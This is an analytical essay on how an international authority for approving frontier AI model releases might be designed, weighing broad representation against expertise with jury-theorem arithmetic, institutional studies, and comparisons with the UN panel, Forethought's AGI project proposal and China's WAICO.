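Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which a body earns by letting people take part in its decisions, from output legitimacy, which it earns by solving their problems. If critics are right that broad representation costs technical competence, a release authority can gain input legitimacy only by giving up some output legitimacy, which could be a bad trade-off when a wrong approval is permanent.

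### The technical part of a ruling

A ruling on a release combines an estimate of what the model can do with a judgement of how much risk to accept given the benefits. Experts should settle most of the estimate. Suppose evaluators give 40 people with no scientific training a set of laboratory tasks that stand in for steps in making a pathogen. Twenty can use the model and 20 have only a search engine. Six of the model's users succeed, compared with three of the others. Specialists have to decide whether the tasks were realistic, whether the testers got the model to perform as well as it can, and what the result implies about a real attack. Governors should defer to them on these questions, whether they come from Malawi or Belgium.

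Now suppose the evaluators put the chance of serious harm at 3%. By the calculation used earlier for default rules, a country should favour release if:

chance of harm < benefit ÷ harm

In a country that already has cheap hosted access to similar models, the possible harm from a release might be 100 times the benefit, so the country should accept a risk of that harm of up to 1%. In a country whose hospitals can't afford hosted access, the benefit might be five times as large and the harm the same, so it should accept up to 5%. If the risk is 3%, the richer country should vote against the release and the poorer one for it. They agree on every technical fact, so technical expertise can't settle which of them is right. A board made up only of the richer kind of country would refuse the model, and its members might sincerely believe they had decided on scientific grounds alone.

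The division is imperfect. Evaluators have to choose which harms to look for, and whether to give the board their best guess or a cautious upper limit. Some relevant facts are also outside their field, such as how well Kenyan payment firms could withstand a cyberattack.

The critics' first premise is therefore much stronger for an authority that only decides whether a model has crossed an existing threshold than for one that sets the threshold.

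### Where the expertise is

The second premise is largely true. Okolo and Raji note that many leading universities for AI are in the United States and Britain, and that most Global Majority countries have few researchers at the main conferences. They also see signs of change, including growing AI centres in Bangalore, Jakarta, Johannesburg, Lagos and São Paulo.

But they also cite a count in which companies produced 55% of notable AI models. Much of the knowledge therefore belongs to firms, and a civil servant in Oslo may have no more direct experience of a frontier model than one in Nairobi. The engineers who do have that experience would not normally become governors, since governments tend to send diplomats and officials to such boards. A rich country's real advantage is that its governor can consult a well-staffed testing institute before the meeting. An authority can share that kind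 of advice among countries more easily than it can share seats.

### Counting mistakes with the jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a result about majority votes, now known as the jury theorem. A group has to choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each member has the same chance *p* of choosing correctly, and the members' mistakes are independent of one another. If *p* is above 50%, a majority is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For a group with an odd number of members *n*, the chance that the majority is right is:

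the sum, for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. With five members who are each right 80% of the time, all five are right in 33% of cases, exactly four in 41% and exactly three in 20%, so a majority is right in 94% of cases.

The table compares this small expert board with larger ones. The last column covers the case in which the model is dangerous and two members, perhaps from host states, vote to release it whatever they believe. On the mixed boards, these two are among the five experts.

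| Board | Majority is right | Majority refuses a dangerous model despite two biased votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 members at 80% | 94% | 51% |
| 15 members at 70% | 95% | 83% |
| 15 members at 60% | 79% | 57% |
| 5 members at 80% and 10 at 70% | 98% | 88% |
| 5 members at 80% and 10 at 60% | 92% | 71% |

Fifteen moderately competent members do at least as well as five experts if each member is right at least about 69% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, the larger board makes more than three times as many mistakes as the expert one. If a misleading dossier left each member with only a 45% chance of being right, the majority of fifteen would be right just 35% of the time, and adding more members would lower that figure further.

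The third premise depends on how weak the new members are and whether they replace the experts or join them. Adding ten members at 60% to five experts lowers the board's accuracy by only two or three percentage points. The last column also favors breadth. With two biased votes on the board of five, all three unbiased members have to be right to stop a dangerous release, which nearly halves the board's accuracy. Even the board of fifteen at 60% does better. The critics overlook that the countries with the most expertise are often those with a company to protect.

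These figures all depend on members making mistakes independently, so that one member's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. A shared briefing can remove this independence. If all fifteen members follow the same briefing, the board is right exactly as often as the briefing, and so is a board of five. If fifteen members who are each right 70% of the time follow a common briefing in half their cases, and the briefing is also right 70% of the time, the board's accuracy falls from 95% to about 82%. Experts can share errors too, especially if they trained together and use the same tests. Many IPCC authors from different countries, for example, had trained at the same institutions.

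On a real release board, most governors would depend heavily on a single technical report. Adding seats would therefore neither raise nor lower the board's error rate much, and the quality of the report would affect it far more.

The theorem also leaves out the effect of discussion before a vote. A Bangladeshi governor who shows her colleagues that a model's safeguards fail in Bengali may correct the whole board at once, even if her judgement on other technical questions is poor. But discussion can spread a confident colleague's error just as quickly.

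Competence matters more directly on the panel that writes the report. Tech Policy Press's objection to the UN panel's nationality limit has some merit here, because a quota makes the panel less accurate if it brings in weaker reviewers. If five independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, their majority decision is right 94% of the time. Replacing two of them with reviewers who are right 70% of the time lowers that to 91%, and replacing them with reviewers who are right 60% of the time lowers it to 87%.

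The UN had so many applicants that its limit probably excluded some excellent people in favour of others nearly as good. More expertise would be lost in a narrow specialism such as pathogens, where a pool might have very few qualified reviewers from developing countries. An authority should apply its quotas only among people who meet the same standard of skill, and open a place to everyone if nobody eligible under the quota meets it.

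### Membership and performance in existing institutions

Data on existing institutions provide a rougher test. *Making International Institutions Work* (Lall, 2023) covers 54 of them, mostly in development, health, humanitarian aid and the environment. Lall measured performance with six sets of ratings by donor governments. He also surveyed officials about how much freedom staff had from member states in practice, and compared this with their freedom under the formal rules.

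Institutions whose staff had more freedom in practice performed better. An increase of one standard deviation in practical autonomy was associated with a rise in the average rating from the median to the 74th percentile, compared with only the 52nd for the same increase in formal autonomy. The relationship probably runs both ways, since states may give successful institutions more freedom, but Lall's further tests suggest that the effect of autonomy on performance is stronger.

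He found little evidence that institutions with fewer members do better. Three of the six sets of ratings leaned that way, but the average of all six showed almost no relationship. He found somewhat more evidence that performance suffers when members' foreign policies differ widely. He also linked geographical diversity to lower autonomy, but that result is hard to interpret because the diversity formula printed in the book gives a higher score when members come from fewer regions.

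Lall's earlier article, *Beyond Institutional Design*, makes the same point by comparing two UN food agencies. The World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization both have nearly every state as a member, a board that seats about a quarter of them, and around 4,000 staff. Yet among 50 organisations that the British and Australian governments rated, the World Food Programme ranked eighth and the Food and Agriculture Organization fifth from the bottom. Breadth of membership can't explain the gap, because it is the same in both. Lall attributes the gap mainly to governments using the Food and Agriculture Organization more for narrow national ends.

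This is only indirect evidence about a release authority. The data record how many states belong to each institution, so they don't show whether a board with more governors from poor countries makes worse technical decisions. The ratings come from rich donors, and most of the institutions deliver aid. A release authority would be more like bodies that broker agreements and monitor compliance. Lall finds that these bodies tend to have less autonomy, though only the result for brokering agreements is statistically clear. States can easily watch and interfere with such work. An authority's founders should therefore worry at least as much about pressure on its evaluators as about the number of seats.

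### What makes people accept an international body

The fourth premise depends on the assumption that broad representation earns acceptance. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) tested this with an experiment on about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. A control group rated their confidence in the UN or the IMF from 0 to 10. Other groups, chosen at random, first read a short statement describing one good quality of the organisation, for example that the UN held its meetings about military conflicts in public. Any difference in average confidence should therefore come from the statement.

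| Quality in the statement | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good for democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

All six increases were statistically significant, so input and output both earned confidence. An equal say, the quality closest to broad representation, had the smallest effect. For the IMF taken alone it was the only one of the six with no significant effect, and in questions about the UN's work on climate change none of them had one. (The separate results rest on fewer answers, which makes real effects harder to detect.)

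These results suggest that seats alone may not make an authority popular. They also weaken the critics' argument, because competence is a source of legitimacy too, and a board that made obvious mistakes would lose acceptance however broad its membership. Openness appears to increase acceptance more than an equal say does, which is a problem for an authority that has to keep some of its evidence secret.

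The experiment measured ordinary people's reactions to one short statement, though, and a release authority would need governments willing to enforce its rulings. It also combined answers from four countries, so the average could hide a strong wish among people in the Philippines for an equal say. Dellmuth and colleagues also cite research by Tana Johnson, who found that organisations are seen as less legitimate when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say.

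On this evidence, the better argument for giving developing countries seats is that a release carries different risks and benefits for them, which a board without them would probably weigh badly.

### The staff behind a seat

A governor needs staff to help her read a technical dossier. Climate negotiations provide the most evidence on what happens to countries that can't send enough people. Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025), in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, describe summits where small delegations can't keep up. In 2014 one observer counted at least 17 meetings at once, and in 2019 the final session overran by more than 40 hours. Large delegations can send a specialist to each meeting and rest in shifts.

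Klöck and colleagues draw on earlier surveys and observations to suggest 15 delegates as a rough minimum for taking full part in climate summits. In the official participant lists for the summits from 2015 to 2023, 31 countries averaged fewer than 15 delegates, and 105 sent 15 or fewer at least once. The gap has narrowed, and only 16 countries sent so few in 2023. UNEP DTU Partnership's *Delegation size and equity in climate negotiations* also reports that poorer countries' delegations have grown considerably since the 2015 Paris summit.

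Delegation size is a crude measure of negotiating skill, because delegation lists include security staff, campaigners and company representatives. Rwanda's delegation went from 11 people at one summit to 191 at another, and its negotiating skill can hardly have changed as much.

Larger delegations don't always get better results either. Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, interviewed delegates and coded their public statements on eight issues. He measured how far each country's original position was from the 2010 Cancún agreement, giving more weight to the issues the country cared about most. Countries with larger economies and those more vulnerable to climate change did better. Countries with extreme positions or a large share of emissions did worse. Weiler had expected resources such as delegation size and negotiating skill to help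 too, but he doesn't list them among the most important factors.

His measure is limited because the Cancún agreement was only a stage in longer negotiations, and a country can end up close to the outcome by luck. Still, the finding that vulnerability helped is encouraging for poor countries. A government that can show how a release would affect its people may have some influence without a large staff, though it needs some staff to show this.

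A release board would probably need far fewer than 15 people per country, since it could meet in one room with one agenda. Klöck and colleagues propose shortening the climate agenda as well as paying for more delegates, and a board could shorten its own agenda by hearing three difficult cases at a meeting instead of ten. The UN climate convention's trust fund pays for two delegates from each eligible country and three from least developed countries and small island states, according to Oxford Climate Policy's *Procedural justice and (in-) equitable participation in climate negotiations*. For a release board, paying for diplomats to travel would not be enough, because each delegation would also need someone who can read a test report.

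### A technical body that reports and a board that decides

An authority could avoid much of the conflict between breadth and competence by dividing the work between two bodies. A technical body, chosen mainly for skill, would report what a model can do, and a political board, chosen for broad representation, would decide whether to accept the risk. Morse and colleagues proposed a similar pairing for the UN's scientific panel.

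One objection is that whoever writes the technical report decides the case. In the laboratory test described above, six of 20 people succeeded with the model and three of 20 without it. The writer could truthfully state that the model doubled the success rate, that 70% of its users still failed, or that chance alone could easily produce a difference this large in such a small test. A governor would probably vote to refuse after reading only the first statement, but might vote to approve after reading only the last.

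The authority would need ways to limit the power of the people who write its report, whether its board was broad or narrow. Defenders of broad representation can argue that governors from host states would also read a report somebody else had written, and would have less reason to question one that suited their companies.

A standard format would help, with every report required to give the raw numbers, the result without the model, the range of uncertainty and any dissent. The authority could also forbid evaluators to recommend a vote. Like the recusal rules, the format should be in place before the first case. The board could let any five governors order a further test or a second opinion, with a time limit to prevent them from delaying a case for months.

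These rules wouldn't cover dangers that nobody thought to test for, which is another reason to let every reviewer on a varied panel order tests. Letting governments control the list of tests would invite the interference that Lall associates with poor performance. A reasonable compromise is to let governments add tests but never remove them. Evaluators might then waste some time on pointless requests, but no host state could use the rule to hide a weakness in its own company's model.

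### Shared advisers and training

Governors from developing countries would need their own advisers to use these rights. The Global Fund's constituency funding is one model for paying them, but small teams of generalists could not cover pathogens, cyberattacks and the statistics of testing. A shared office could hire a specialist in each field and serve every developing-country group on the board.

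Under the jury theorem, 12 governors who follow the same shared adviser contribute only one opinion to the technical question, and one mistake by the adviser misleads them all. A developer or host state would also need to win over only one office. Two smaller offices in different regions would reduce both risks, though each would have fewer specialists. Each group could also keep at least one adviser of its own, partly to check the shared office's work.

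The advisers should explain the evidence and leave the vote to the governors. Joint positions also have a political drawback. Oxford Climate Policy observes that the compromises climate coalitions reach may be far from what a particular member wants. India and Malawi could accept the same account of a model's abilities and still have good reasons to vote differently.

Training is cheaper but slower. A two-week course could teach a diplomat to ask how many people took part in a test, what they could do without the model, and whether the testers had tried to remove its safeguards. The course will not make her an evaluator, but those questions would expose many weak reports. The benefit ends when she leaves the job, so courses would need to be regular and open to the officials who support her.

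Building expertise in developing countries would take years. The authority could speed this up by having testing institutes in those countries carry out part of each evaluation, which would also give it results from outside the host state. It would have to pay well enough to keep the institutes' staff, since companies abroad would want to hire them too.

### Access to dangerous test results

Some test results, such as a transcript with instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, could help an attacker even if the authority blocks the model's release. Giving every governor the full file would be reckless, but a governor who sees only the conclusion has to take it on trust. The authority could set different levels of access for different kinds of material.

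| Material | Who could read it |
|---|---|
| The finding, an outline of the tests, dissents and the board's reasons | The public, after the ruling |
| Success rates, detailed methods and the developer's confidential evidence | Every governor and a few named advisers |
| Transcripts with dangerous instructions, and access to the model's weights | The review team and a few vetted specialists, at a secure site |

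Governors would seldom need the most dangerous material. To judge the risk from the laboratory test, a governor needs to know that six of 20 people succeeded and what they achieved, but not the instructions they followed. The IAEA already separates information in a similar way. Its inspection agreements restrict what its staff may pass on about a country's nuclear plants, but let the Board receive specific information it needs for its work.

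The vetted specialists would let governors check a summary without reading the secrets behind it. Each half of the board could choose some of the specialists. They would read the complete file, then tell all the governors whether the summary was accurate and whether it left out anything important. People chosen by developing countries would therefore see the most sensitive evidence.

As with reviewers, host states should not be able to exclude specialists they find inconvenient. The authority should therefore vet specialists itself, apply the same standard to every nationality, and grant access based on each person's role.

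It should also make developers justify each request for secrecy to an official who has no part in the ruling. Otherwise a company could label an embarrassing result as dangerous, and most of the governors would vote without seeing it.

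## Whether the states that host the leading developers would accept it

Rules on access to secret evidence would bind a host state only if it joined the treaty, which is voluntary. The United States or China would join only if it expected to do better inside the authority than outside. Every seat or vote that the treaty gives to other countries makes membership a little less attractive to the United States and China. If they stayed out, developing countries could hold half the seats on the board of an authority with no power over the companies that worry them.

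### What a host state would weigh

A host state has reason to join if:

yearly benefits it gets only by joining > adverse rulings per year × average cost of each

Suppose those benefits are worth $10 billion a year to the host state, and each ruling against its wishes costs it $4 billion. Joining is worthwhile if it expects two adverse rulings a year, but not three. If it expects one a year under a double majority and four under a simple majority, it will join only under the double majority. The figures are invented, but developing countries would face this kind of choice. A simple majority would give them more power on the board, but the board would have no authority over the host's companies because the host would not have joined.

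The United States has less reason to join if other states would restrain their developers anyway, because it would benefit from their restraint without joining. A treaty could prevent this by taking effect only once named host states had ratified it, but any one of those states could then stop the authority from existing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which requires ratification by 44 named states, opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force.

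The other approach is to penalize states for staying out. Members could close their markets to any company that published a model the authority had refused. India and Brazil, acting with the European Union, have markets large enough that losing access would hurt a company. Malawi's market is too small to have that effect, but it could join their ban.

### What the United States and China did in 2026

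The clearest test so far was a vote on the UN's scientific panel on AI, which cannot give orders to anyone. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. According to UNRIC, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

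The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the bloc had long called for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in governing AI, and she regretted that anyone had requested a vote.

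The count shows that UN work on AI has wide support, but supporting an advisory panel requires almost nothing of a government. The American vote is more informative, because a government that objects even to advice would presumably object more strongly to a board that could stop an American company from publishing a model. China's delegate raised no such objection and asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue, but that doesn't show that China would let foreign governors rule on a model from Alibaba.

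A few months later the American government used the control that a host state already has. According to Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, an export-control suspension took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later the Department of Commerce authorised the model's release to about 100 American institutions. The White House made both decisions, and European officials complained of depending on Washington. This account comes from an opinion article in which Accascina argues for a larger UN role, so the details deserve some caution.

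If his account is right, the United States has little reason to share a power it can use alone. But the episode changes what other countries will ask for. A hospital in Dhaka that relied on a hosted American model could lose it overnight because of a decision Bangladesh had no part in. That makes both published weights and a treaty promise of uninterrupted hosted access more valuable to Bangladesh. Such a promise would somewhat limit the United States' freedom of action but would not expose any company's secrets.

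Accascina is hopeful because nuclear capability was similarly concentrated in two rival powers in 1953, yet the IAEA was operating four years later. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the IAEA mostly inspects states without nuclear weapons, whereas a release authority would have to rule on models developed in the states that founded it.

He also suggests starting smaller, with a UN evaluation unit. The companies would extend to it the voluntary testing agreements they already have with the British and American institutes. This would not need a treaty, but a host government could still block it by using export controls to forbid a company from sharing its model.

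The United States and China have begun to deal with each other directly on AI, through a dialogue announced on 26 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. An authority has less to offer either country if they can settle the gravest risks between themselves, but it will hardly work if they can't. Developing countries therefore have some interest in the dialogue's success, even though it gives them no seat. Ahead of the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, China's ambassador in Washington also invited the United States to join Waico, a Chinese-led AI organisation described below, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

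### Starting with a small club

One way around the participation problem is to satisfy the most important host state first and admit other countries later. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought presents as unfinished work, sets out such a plan in unusual detail. It proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project's members would vote on whether to publish the model weights, although the project is not designed as a release authority.

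The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. Members would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive 10% without having to join, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could also buy non-voting equity.

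Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold on its own. Publishing a model's weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so the United States could block any release. The founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough to approve a release without any votes from developing countries. If they had 66%, the remaining members could block a release by voting together. A developing country offered terms like these should check such margins before it argues about the number of seats.

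Countries outside the project but "in good standing", because they had stopped training frontier models, would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the equity, with half divided equally and half by population. If every other UN member qualified, India would receive about 1% of the equity and Malawi about 0.04%. Board seats would go to countries with more than 1% of the investment, so Malawi would have none.

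This isn't obviously a bad deal for Malawi. If the project one day paid out $1 trillion a year, Malawi's share would be about $400 million. In return, it would give up training frontier models, which it has no prospect of doing soon. India would give up much more. The offer is also a threat, because a country that refused would lose its AI-related trade. And Malawi would have no vote to defend its benefits if the founders later decided to cut them.

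Forethought concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to give other countries some control. Compensating the excluded countries would be harder for a release authority, because it would have no profits to share. Its founders would have to offer something else, such as hosted access or money for testing institutes.

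Forethought argues that the United States would join partly to share costs, attract foreign engineers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets. Forethought therefore recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington. Developing countries could copy the tactic, but few control anything in the supply chain that the United States cannot do without.

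Developing countries' main worry about a club should be that its first rules will outlast the reasons for them. Forethought's proposed treaty would be interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. It is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, whose history is fairly encouraging. Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964 gave the American participant 61% of the votes, but the permanent one, in force from 1973, capped any member at 40%. The IAEA's 1999 amendment, however, has stalled, which shows that an organisation's existing rules can be hard to change.

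A deadline helps latecomers only if the treaty also specifies what happens when members miss it. If the old votes stay in force until everyone agrees on new ones, the founders can keep their advantage by withholding agreement. It would be better for a board already described in the treaty, with its reserved seats and double majority, to take over automatically on a set date. The host states would know about this change from the start, and some might refuse to join because of it. But a developing country that can't get this promise before the authority exists is unlikely to get it afterwards.

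### Starting with every state

The universal route opens the treaty to all states from the start and usually runs through the UN. Developing countries would help write the formula for seats when it is easiest to change. China would also be more likely to take part, as Forethought accepts. But a treaty that nearly every state can accept may give its institutions very little power.

A committee approved the World Health Organization's 2025 Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. India Today NE's *WHO adopts first global Pandemic Agreement* quotes a clause under which the organisation's secretariat has no authority to order changes in national law or require governments to take specific actions. An authority on AI model releases with the same clause could not refuse a release.

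The United States left the pandemic treaty talks before the WHO adopted the treaty. Rich and developing countries disagreed about access to vaccines, and they postponed the details of how states would share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments derived from them. TRT World's *WHO adopts pandemic treaty to tackle future health crises* explains that countries could not ratify the agreement until they had settled these details. An AI treaty would follow the same pattern if it created the board first and left guaranteed access to models for later. Developing countries would then commit to the restrictions before knowing what they would get in return.

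A universal treaty can also take effect without a major power. The high seas treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, took effect in January 2026 with China, Japan and Brazil among its members but not the United States, according to The Brussels Times' *WWF urges Belgium 'to put its money where its mouth is'*. A marine reserve is still useful if one large country stays out of the treaty, at least while that country's ships stay away, but a ban on publishing a model is much less useful because one uncooperative host state can undo it.

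Opening membership to all states doesn't remove the advantage of joining early either. The high seas treaty's first conference, in January 2027, will set up its secretariat, expert bodies and funding, and only parties can vote or nominate experts. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* reports that 22 of the 104 parties are African, and that another 32 African states will miss these decisions unless they complete ratification by 12 December. It warns that early procedural choices often have lasting effects, and not always in Africa's favour.

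A few ratifications can matter a great deal. Rules on sharing the benefits from marine genetic resources need a three-quarters majority. If all 104 parties vote, 27 can block a decision, and Africa has 22. It would need six more parties rather than five, because each new party also raises the total. To block a two-thirds vote, it would need 20 more than it has now. Under a release treaty with the same rules, governments that had their parliaments ready to ratify would gain influence, which is easier than winning an extra seat in the negotiations.

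The two routes can also overlap. In March 2026, 66 WTO members, covering about 70% of world trade, adopted a way to bring an agreement on electronic commerce into force among themselves. They are still trying to add it to the WTO's own rules, according to EIN Presswire's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force*. That step needs the consent of the whole membership, so countries outside the group keep some influence over the final terms, though less than if the agreement could not start without them.

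A release authority could use a similar sequence. All UN members would negotiate the formula for allocating seats, and the treaty would take effect among a smaller group once the main host states had ratified it. States that ratified later would take the seats already reserved for them. This would work only if the host states accepted the UN as the place to negotiate, which the United States currently does not.

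At the first Global Dialogue, UN Secretary-General Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a capacity-building network. He is now stepping down after ten years, and his successor will inherit both plans. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of successor is critical for AI governance. The United States and China can each veto a candidate in the Security Council, so the universal route needs some consent from the host states long before they ratify anything.

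### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Ten were African and 12 Asian, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures by the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

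No member of the G7 or the EU was among the first 29. China presents the organisation as a remedy for exclusion. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) describes developing countries as seriously under-represented in AI governance. This is true of most existing bodies, though as a Chinese state newspaper, Economic Daily has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

The organisation's design before the signing is the subject of a study by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They compared it with 14 other bodies and agreements and scored how strongly each emphasised certain principles, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each:

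orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN's panel and dialogue 0, and the EU's AI Act −2. The scale is skewed towards positive scores, because a body that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1. The scores also depend on how the researchers read public documents, which for WAICO were mostly promises. Still, the study identifies a real difference in who may join, as WAICO is open to any state while several Western-led bodies expect members to share certain political values.

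A developing country should look most closely at how the members will make decisions. In June, Guey and colleagues found that WAICO had not yet defined who would fund it or who would make its decisions. Xinhua's account of the signed agreement describes the organisation's aims but gives no rules for seats or votes. Open membership does not guarantee members an equal say. If contributions determined votes, for example, China could dominate a body in which nearly every other member was a developing country.

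WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting an open-source ecosystem, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states. None of the functions RCC lists involves refusing a model release. WAICO is therefore a rival for members' attention and loyalty more than for the authority's main task, but its support for open models could make its members reluctant to restrict them.

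The organisation is still being set up. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that there were 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Russia has also accepted the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date when both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it took effect, which may be a mix-up of two separate dates.

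### How rival forums change the bargaining

A country with a good alternative can ask for more, because it loses less if the talks fail. The table below illustrates this with invented figures. An authority that everyone joined would be worth 100 units. Each side must get at least what it could have without the authority, and the two sides split the rest equally.

| Situation | Host states' alternative | Developing countries' alternative | Left to split | Host states get | Developing countries get |
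|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival forum | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| Developing countries have a better alternative | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Both sides have better alternatives | 60 | 30 | 10 | 65 | 35 |

In the second row, developing countries gain ten units from a rival forum. In the third, the host states' alternatives have improved by as much, and the gain disappears. Both sides also have far less to lose if the talks fail, so a small disagreement could end them. If the two alternatives together were worth more than 100, no agreement could satisfy both sides.

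WAICO gives countries that mainly want access to AI a better alternative to joining a release authority. President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for fair and affordable access to models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. If China delivers the training and access, Indonesia or Tanzania can ask a release authority for more than a seat and a travel allowance.

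WAICO does much less for a government that mainly fears a reckless release. It can't stop an American company from publishing a model, and objecting to a Chinese model there would be awkward. The states that host the leading developers will know that such a government still needs the authority.

China also has a better alternative to an authority than it once did, because it now leads a forum with dozens of members. The United States has Pax Silica, its initiative to protect supply chains for AI and chips, and its dialogue with China. Developing countries gain most while the two compete for their support. If Washington and Beijing reached a settlement with each other, the signatures of countries such as Pakistan or Togo would matter less to both.

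A government doesn't have to choose between the two projects yet. Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and the September statement by Stubb and Støre. Others could do the same and delay ratifying either project until they had seen its rules on seats, votes and access, because a host state will offer fewer concessions to a government that has already committed.
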